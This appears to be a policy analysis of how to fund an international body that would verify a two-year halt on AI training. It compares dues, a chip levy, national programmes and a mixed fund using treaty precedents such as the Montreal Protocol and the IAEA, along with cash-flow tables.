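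A threshold does not settle what happens to money already paid if the collection fails. In *Organizing Groups for Collective Action*, Dawes, Orbell and colleagues (1986) gave five dollars to each member of seven-person groups of strangers, who could keep the money or contribute it. If enough members contributed, three in some groups and five in others, all seven received ten dollars, including those who had kept their five. About half contributed when they would lose their money if the collection failed. Promising a refund in that case raised the share only to about six in ten. When the experimenters instead took five dollars from non-contributors after a successful collection, nearly nine in ten contributed.

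With the refund, people no longer feared wasting their money, but they were still tempted to let others pay. That is a reason for an AI body to combine refunds with mandatory dues. States would pay their first dues into an account that returns the money if the agreement does not take effect. Once it took effect, every member would owe its share. Mandatory dues are much harder to enforce between governments, since nobody can take the money from them.

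Participants also need to know how much they must raise together. In the experiment in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, groups had to give at least 132 dollars to be certain of averting a shared disaster, and they did not give that much. The paper suggests that uncertainty about the target may have to fall to between 10 and 30 per cent of its value before people cooperate reliably. Estimates of the cost of verifying a halt range from 58 million to 31 billion dollars a year. Governments should therefore set a fixed sum as the threshold and avoid wording such as "adequate funding".

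The sum could be 355 million dollars for the first year, which is the American and Chinese shares on the UN scale plus half of what all other states owe. It would pay for a year of inspections (192 million), half the research programme (70 million) and edge taps for all 20 million chips (88 million). The halt unavoidably could not start without the United States and China, but no other state could block it alone.

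### Pledges that depend on other pledges

Donors to the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries, the International Development Association, have long used conditional pledges. In the round that began in 1980, the US Congress spread the American contribution over four years instead of three. The other donors had the right to hold back their own contributions in proportion, and many did at first. The fund's new lending fell by more than a fifth in fiscal 1982. Other donors later gave extra money to fill part of the gap.

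The clause protected the other donors from paying more than their share, but it also made the total shortfall larger. If every member of an AI body could cut its dues in proportion to the American shortfall, and the United States paid only half its 110 million, the others could halve their 390 million too. The body would then lose 250 million instead of 55 million. The United States might pay more readily if it knew this, but a president who wanted to weaken the inspectorate would have an easy way to do it. Conditional pledges are safer before the agreement takes force than after.

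Matching has a similar problem. US law limits the country to 33 per cent of contributions to the Global Fund, which fights AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, so the United States gives roughly one dollar for every two from others. Each dollar from a small donor therefore brings in another 50 cents, which is a good reason to give. In 2022 donors pledged 15.7 billion dollars, short of the fund's target of 18 billion. The United States pledged 6 billion of that, but the other donors' 9.7 billion could release only about 4.8 billion of the American money.

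In a moratorium, matching pledges would work best for the research budget and for third countries' equipment, where a late or missing payment does limited harm. Inspectors' salaries, by contrast, must be paid whether or not other donors contribute.

### What a body can withhold from states that don't pay

Large debtors have rarely worried about losing a vote, so some organisations withhold a service instead. In the mid-1990s EUMETSAT, the European weather satellite agency, began encrypting its satellite images so that weather services outside its member states had to buy a licence. Its membership has since grown from 17 states to 30, although many of the new members were central and eastern European countries joining other European bodies at the same time.

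An AI body could likewise withhold its inspection reports from a state that is behind on its payments. Brazil might pay 7.1 million dollars a year to learn whether the United States and China were keeping the halt, though it would benefit from the halt even without the reports. Withholding reports from China would be self-defeating, since China would join a halt largely to get them. If it couldn't see the results from American data centres, it would have to assume the United States was breaking the halt.

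Contracts are easier to withhold from states that don't pay. The European Space Agency spends most of each member's contribution on work by that country's companies, which gives finance ministries a reason to pay apart from the public good. Under the reference budget, an AI body would buy $476 million of equipment in its first year, and it could restrict bidding to companies from paid-up states. The restriction would raise prices somewhat. Inspectors from rival states would need to examine the devices with or without it.

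Withholding advanced chips is the strongest way to press countries to pay, because so few companies make them. But it would work mainly on middle-sized states that buy chips and owe little, since the American government controls much of the supply and China has its own chipmakers. A training moratorium would also reduce demand for new chips. Cutting a country off over a few million dollars in dues would look absurd given the trade it would disrupt.

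### The Montreal Protocol's fund and its trade limits

The Montreal Protocol is the best precedent for using trade to make states join a treaty. Its original trade clause, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 4*, required parties to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty taking force. From 1993, poorer parties could not export the chemicals to non-parties. Each state that joined shrank the market open to those outside. Barrett and Dannenberg describe this as a tipping design, in which joining becomes the better choice once enough others have joined, and they cite research that found early members had induced others to follow.

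Poorer countries still objected to the cost of switching to substitutes. In 1990 the parties agreed to create a fund, paid for by richer members, to cover those extra costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every state in the world had ratified the treaty, according to the WTO. Because the trade limits also made staying out expensive, it is hard to say how much each measure contributed.

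The fund has lasted for over three decades, but its income has been uneven. For 2021 to 2023 the parties agreed on 540 million dollars, including 475 million in new contributions, according to IISD. The pandemic delayed the talks, so they reached that agreement only in July 2022, halfway through the period. For 2024 to 2026 they agreed on just under 1 billion, the largest sum so far. In November 2026 they agreed on 695 million for the next three years, including 335 million left over from earlier years.

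The parties approved between 41 and 57 per cent of what the treaty's own experts had estimated, which allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) gives as 1.230 billion to 1.692 billion dollars. The Ozone Secretariat considers the package adequate, while EcoPortal reports that many delegates did not. Trade limits evidently don't make rich members generous, since the limits apply to states outside the treaty and a member that gives too little loses nothing.

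An AI agreement could copy the ozone treaty by paying for monitoring in smaller host countries and banning chip sales to states that refuse to join. But the ozone treaty restricted trade in the chemicals it was phasing out, whereas a chip ban would also cut off hospitals and banks that run permitted models. Excluded states could also retaliate. Barrett and Dannenberg show that linking trade to a public good works less often when outsiders can answer with tariffs of their own, and a promise not to retaliate is hard to believe. In 2025, during its trade dispute with the United States, China restricted exports of rare earths, which chipmaking equipment needs. Barrett and Dannenberg also note that the WTO would probably view limits agreed on by many states more favorably than limits set by one country.

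### Refusing to pay and refusing inspection

A state can break an agreement by shutting inspectors out or by not paying its bill, and the two breaches call for different penalties. Gan's game shows why a threat to restart training in response to cheating is believable. A country that discovers its rival training in secret gets a payoff of 0.6 if it keeps waiting and 1.0 if it restarts its own programme, so the rival can expect it to restart. If the rival only owes money, the halt still holds. Unless covering the debt costs more than the halt is worth, the country will pay it, so the rival has little reason to believe a threat to restart.

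Expelling a member for not paying its dues leaves the remaining members worse off. If an AI body expelled China for failing to pay a year's dues of $100 million, it would save about $19 million on inspections but stop monitoring about 2 million chips, enough for 20 clusters that could each carry out a banned training run. Expelling the United States would leave 14.4 million chips unmonitored. A government that regretted the moratorium might welcome expulsion, because it could restart training and blame the body.

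Milder penalties can have the same result. In June 1994 the IAEA's board cut off technical aid to North Korea for obstructing inspections. Three days later North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the agency. Inspectors stayed at its main nuclear site and monitored a freeze there under a separate deal with the United States, until North Korea expelled them in December 2002.

A state or territory can lose its IAEA membership and remain under inspection, as Taiwan has. The IAEA stopped recognising Taiwan's government as China's representative in 1971. Taiwan has had no vote since and owes no assessed dues, but the agency still inspects its reactors under agreements that involve the United States. The arrangement works because Taiwan has depended on American nuclear supplies and wants to show that it has no weapons programme.

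An AI agreement could separate inspections from payment from the start. A state would have to admit inspectors even if it owed money, and the verification body could not suspend inspections or expel a member for non-payment. States in arrears could instead lose contracts, staff posts and their vote on the budget. These are weak penalties for the United States, but monitoring would continue in its data centres while the body waited to be paid.

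## Four funding arrangements under a two-year test

If the United States and China both withheld their dues throughout a two-year halt, a verification body funded only by dues would need a reserve of $518 million, more than a year's income, to carry out its plans. A body with mixed funding could absorb the same loss with a $225 million fund paid in before the halt began. But this works only if American companies pay a levy directly to the body, and no legislature has agreed to that.

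### The bills and the income

Every arrangement must cover the same costs, which total the reference budget of $1 billion over two years. Inspectors cost $48 million a quarter throughout. In the first year, equipment adds $119 million a quarter and research adds $35 million, bringing the quarterly total to $202 million. In the second year, inspectors are the only cost.

The four arrangements raise the money as follows:

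- With dues only, members owe 500 million a year on the UN scale. The United States owes 110 million, China 100 million and everyone else 290 million. The smaller payers send half in the first quarter and half in the second, China pays in the third, and the United States pays in the fourth.
- With a levy only, companies pay $50 on each new chip and buy 10 million chips a year. The money arrives one quarter after the purchase. American companies pay the body directly in return for relief from a federal tax, and Chinese companies pay through their government.
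- With national programmes only, the United States and China each spend half of the budget on checking the other, and pay their bills as they fall due.
- In the mixture, members pay 225 million into a start-up fund before the halt. Dues on the UN scale cover the inspectors, at 192 million a year. A single charge of $23.80 on each of the 20 million chips installed on the first day covers the equipment, and arrives in the third and fourth quarters, after owners have registered their chips. National laboratories do the research at their own governments' expense.

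The halt starts on 1 January with all the legal work done, nobody can borrow, and prices do not rise.

The payment dates are based on members' recent habits. By early July 2026, 119 of the UN's 193 members had paid, according to The Hitavada's *UN risks going broke by Aug end* (2026). China had paid the CTBTO in full by the end of 2025, but by 9 August 2026 it had paid only part of its 2026 bill. The dates probably assume that smaller payers will pay earlier than they would, since only 104 of the CTBTO's 187 members had paid their 2025 dues in full by the end of that year. The IAEA asks its members to say by 1 January when they will pay so it can forecast its cash, and an AI body should do the same.

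### Cash in hand, quarter by quarter

The table shows how many millions of dollars each arrangement would have left at the end of each quarter if nothing went wrong. A negative figure is the amount the body would need from a reserve.

| Quarter | Bills | Dues only | Levy only | National programmes only | Mixture, including start-up fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 202 | −57 | −202 | 0 | 114 |
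| 2 | 202 | −114 | −279 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 202 | −216 | −356 | 0 | 112 |
| 4 | 202 | −308 | −433 | 0 | 225 |
| 5 | 48 | −211 | −356 | 0 | 233 |
| 6 | 48 | −114 | −279 | 0 | 240 |
| 7 | 48 | −62 | −202 | 0 | 231 |
| 8 | 48 | 0 | −125 | 0 | 225 |

Dues run short even when every member pays, because the equipment must be bought early and the dues arrive evenly over time. A body without a reserve could avoid running out of cash by spreading its purchases over both years. But by the end of the first year it would have bought only 168 million of the 476 million dollars of equipment, so most of the taps inside data centres would arrive in the second half of the halt.

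The levy works less well at the start because it brings in no money for the first three months, when inspectors must still be paid. Its last payment arrives after the halt has ended.

Under the mixed arrangement, the start-up fund falls to $2 million at the end of June, then recovers when the levy comes in. At the end of the two years, the whole $225 million is still there, and the body can return it.

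### When a payer or a market fails

In the first case, the United States pays no dues for two years. If the body is funded only by dues, it loses 220 million dollars, about five months of its average spending. If it pays the inspectors first, then the researchers, it has 58 million dollars left for equipment in the first year. That would buy taps at the edge of data centres for about 13 million of the 20 million chips, but no equipment for the links between pods.

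If China withholds its dues too, the body loses 420 million dollars, or about ten months of spending. In the first year it could not finish the research programme or buy any equipment. By the end of the halt it would have found 56 million dollars for equipment, not enough to install even the cheapest taps at every site.

A verification body that runs short of money might not fund its inspections first. The OPCW, for example, may have to pause its work in Syria, according to Deutsch. Fieldwork is easy to postpone because the travel has not happened yet and the staff keep their jobs. An AI agreement should therefore specify the order in which expenses are paid, with site visits first.

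The levy-only body loses nothing when the United States withholds dues, because American companies pay it directly. If China also withholds, the body loses only the tenth of its income that comes from China. A slump in chip sales hurts it far more. If companies buy half as many chips from the first day, the body receives 438 million dollars during the halt and needs 384 million of that for inspectors, which leaves 54 million for all equipment and research. Charging for installed chips instead of new ones would avoid this.

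Nearly all of the levy's advantages depend on keeping the money out of the US Treasury. If Washington collected the levy and then withheld it, the levy-only body would receive 245 million dollars in two years, less than two-thirds of what its inspectors cost. The mixture would in that case need a reserve of 427 million dollars, slightly more than a body that relied on dues alone. Because American data centres hold 72 per cent of the chips, a levy that passes through national treasuries depends more on the United States than dues do.

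National programmes involve no international dues, so neither arrears nor a fall in chip sales would affect them. They fail when a legislature loses interest. If Congress cancelled the American programme from 1 October of the first year, 197 million dollars of planned work would not be done. American inspectors would leave Chinese data centres while Chinese inspectors continued to work in American ones. A reserve would not help, since China has no reason to pay for Americans to inspect it.

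The same vote in Congress would do much less damage under the mixture. If the United States were doing half of the research, the vote would cancel about 18 million dollars of work, which the body could pay another country's laboratories to finish. If the United States withheld its dues, the start-up fund would still have 141 million dollars at the end of the halt. If China also withheld its dues and its companies' levy, 16 million would remain.

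The mixture also depends on the levy arriving on time. If owners registered their chips one quarter late, the levy would arrive one quarter late, and the start-up fund would have to be 351 million dollars. If the levy never arrived, the fund would have to be 476 million dollars.

### The size of a normal reserve

International bodies keep far smaller reserves. The IAEA's working capital fund for 2026 is 15.2 million euros, which covers less than two weeks of its spending. The agency calls this "a significant risk" in its budget document. The same proportion for an AI body with a budget of 500 million dollars would be about 17 million. Even the increase that the EU supports, to one-twelfth of the budget, would give the AI body only 42 million.

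A reserve of 518 million dollars would therefore be twelve times the size of the one IAEA members have yet to agree on. Members would also have to pay it in at the start, on top of their first year's dues, and governments that could raise that much in advance would have little trouble with funding.

The mixture needs less partly because it pays for equipment separately from dues. Dues can fall far short of equipment costs, as they do at the IAEA. The agency estimated that it needed 34.2 million euros for major investments in 2026, and dues supplied 6.0 million. It needed 8.4 million to replace ageing inspection equipment such as cameras and spectrometers, and dues supplied none of that. It expects donors to pledge the rest.

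### How long before the first payment

All of these figures assume that funding starts on the first day, but precedents suggest that it takes months to start under some arrangements and years under others.

Dues can fund verification quickly if states agree to share the costs before ratification. The CTBTO had staff at work in March 1997, less than six months after its treaty opened for signature. National programmes can start about as fast. The United States launched its seismic research programme in 1959, six months after a panel recommended one. Its missile inspectors reached Soviet bases in July 1988, seven months after the two countries signed the INF Treaty.

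Taxes on companies usually take longer. In August 2022 the US Congress passed a 1 per cent tax on companies that buy back their own shares. The tax applied from January 2023, but the tax authority was still writing the rules, and the first payments were not due until 31 October 2024, more than 26 months after the law passed. Britain announced a tax on large digital companies in October 2018, applied it from April 2020 and set the first payments for 2021. At either pace, if legislators began writing a levy on the first day of a two-year halt, it would raise nothing before the halt ended. They would have to pass it beforehand, with a clause that made it take effect when the halt began.

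Trust funds fall in between. In June 2022, the World Bank's board approved the Pandemic Fund, which helps poorer countries prepare for disease outbreaks. The fund awarded its first grants in July 2023.

The next table summarizes the results. The reserve is the amount, in millions of dollars, that would keep all the planned work on schedule.

| | Dues only | Levy only | National programmes only | Mixture |
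|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve if nothing goes wrong | 308 | 433 | 0 | 223 |
| Reserve if the United States pays no dues | 418 | 433 | 0 | 223 |
| Reserve if the United States and China pay nothing | 518 | 471 | 0 | 223 |
| Reserve if chip purchases halve | 308 | 621 | 0 | 223 |
| Reserve if Congress cancels its programme | 308 | 433 | No reserve would help; 197 of work lost | 223 |
| What stops first without a reserve | Taps between pods | Inspectors' pay, in the first quarter | American inspections in China | Equipment purchases |
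| Likely time from decision to first money | About 6 months | 2 to 3 years | About 6 months | About a year for the start-up fund, 2 to 3 years for the levy |

The mixture requires the most arrangements in advance. If governments had just six months' warning, dues and national programmes would be the only realistic choices, and the body would make a slow start on equipment.

### Whether money paid in advance is safe

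The mixture also depends on a fund that stays unspent until a halt begins. The closest precedent in arms control is the IAEA's fuel reserve in Kazakhstan, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) helped to start with Warren Buffett's money. NTI's offer required both the matching gifts from governments and the IAEA's approval of the reserve, and NTI's *Sam Nunn Applauds EU Contribution to IAEA Fuel Bank* gives a two-year deadline for both conditions.

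Governments and the IAEA both missed NTI's deadline. Once the governments' money was complete, NTI's co-chairman, the former senator Sam Nunn, hoped for approval by September 2009, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *IAEA fuel bank hits 100m milestone*. The IAEA's board approved the reserve in December 2010, more than four years after the offer. NTI evidently let its deadline slip, which helped the fuel bank, but similar leniency from a donor would be bad for a two-year halt.

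The reserve's funding was secure. NTI's *IAEA LEU Bank Donors* (LEU is low-enriched uranium, the usual reactor fuel) shows that every government on the list paid its pledge in full. The European Commission, which had promised up to 24.4 million euros, paid 22.8 million. Donations totaled 150 million dollars, enough to run the reserve for an estimated 20 years, according to NucNet. Because the donors had given the money for one named purpose, the reserve did not need new funding approved every year.

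Who owns the leftover money is less clear. In 2020 the IAEA told the United States that it did not expect to need all of the American gift of about $50 million. The US government moved about $10 million of the gift to cancer treatment and other peaceful uses of nuclear technology, according to ANS Nuclear Cafe's *NNSA reallocates $10 million toward peaceful uses of nuclear technology* (2022). Those are good causes, but the donor made the decision. An AI fund should not let donors withdraw or redirect money during the halt.

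Prepaid money can go unspent if it stays inside a government's budget, as happened with a much larger American fund. From 1983, owners of nuclear power stations paid a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour into the Nuclear Waste Fund so the government could build a permanent store for their used fuel. Congress had to approve all spending from the fund each year, and it stopped paying for the planned store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada after opposition from the state and the Obama administration. In 2013 a court ordered the government to stop charging for a store it was not building. The fund holds more than 40 billion dollars, and the used fuel is still at the power stations.

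The same owners also save for the cost of dismantling their reactors, and this money is better protected. When an owner pays in advance, the NRC's rules require the money to be held in a trust separate from the company's assets and outside its control, so the owner cannot spend it on something else in a bad year.

An AI start-up fund could copy the trust, but it would need somewhere to keep the money. The CTBTO's *Financial Regulations and Rules* (2022) normally limit any single bank to a quarter of the organisation's cash, but allow the Bank for International Settlements in Switzerland, which serves central banks, to hold up to half. China might still object to Western banks, since Western governments froze about 300 billion dollars of the Russian central bank's reserves in 2022. Splitting the fund between banks in several countries would reduce that worry, though each government could still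 freeze the part held in its country.

Accounting rules can also drain a fund, as the UN's old rule on returning unspent money did. It would have made the UN return 420 million dollars in January 2027, about 13 per cent of its 2026 regular budget, according to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026). A start-up fund is deliberately left unspent, so its rules would have to exempt it from such refunds until the halt ended.

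Governments would probably pay in more willingly if they expected the money back. The CTBTO treats payments into its working capital fund as advances credited to each member, and promises to return them within 30 days of approving its final accounts. An AI body could make the same promise but subtract any unpaid dues first. On the UN scale, the United States would put 49.5 million dollars into a fund of 225 million. If it then withheld its dues for two years under the mixture, it would owe 84.5 million, and the body could recover more than half of that by keeping the advance.
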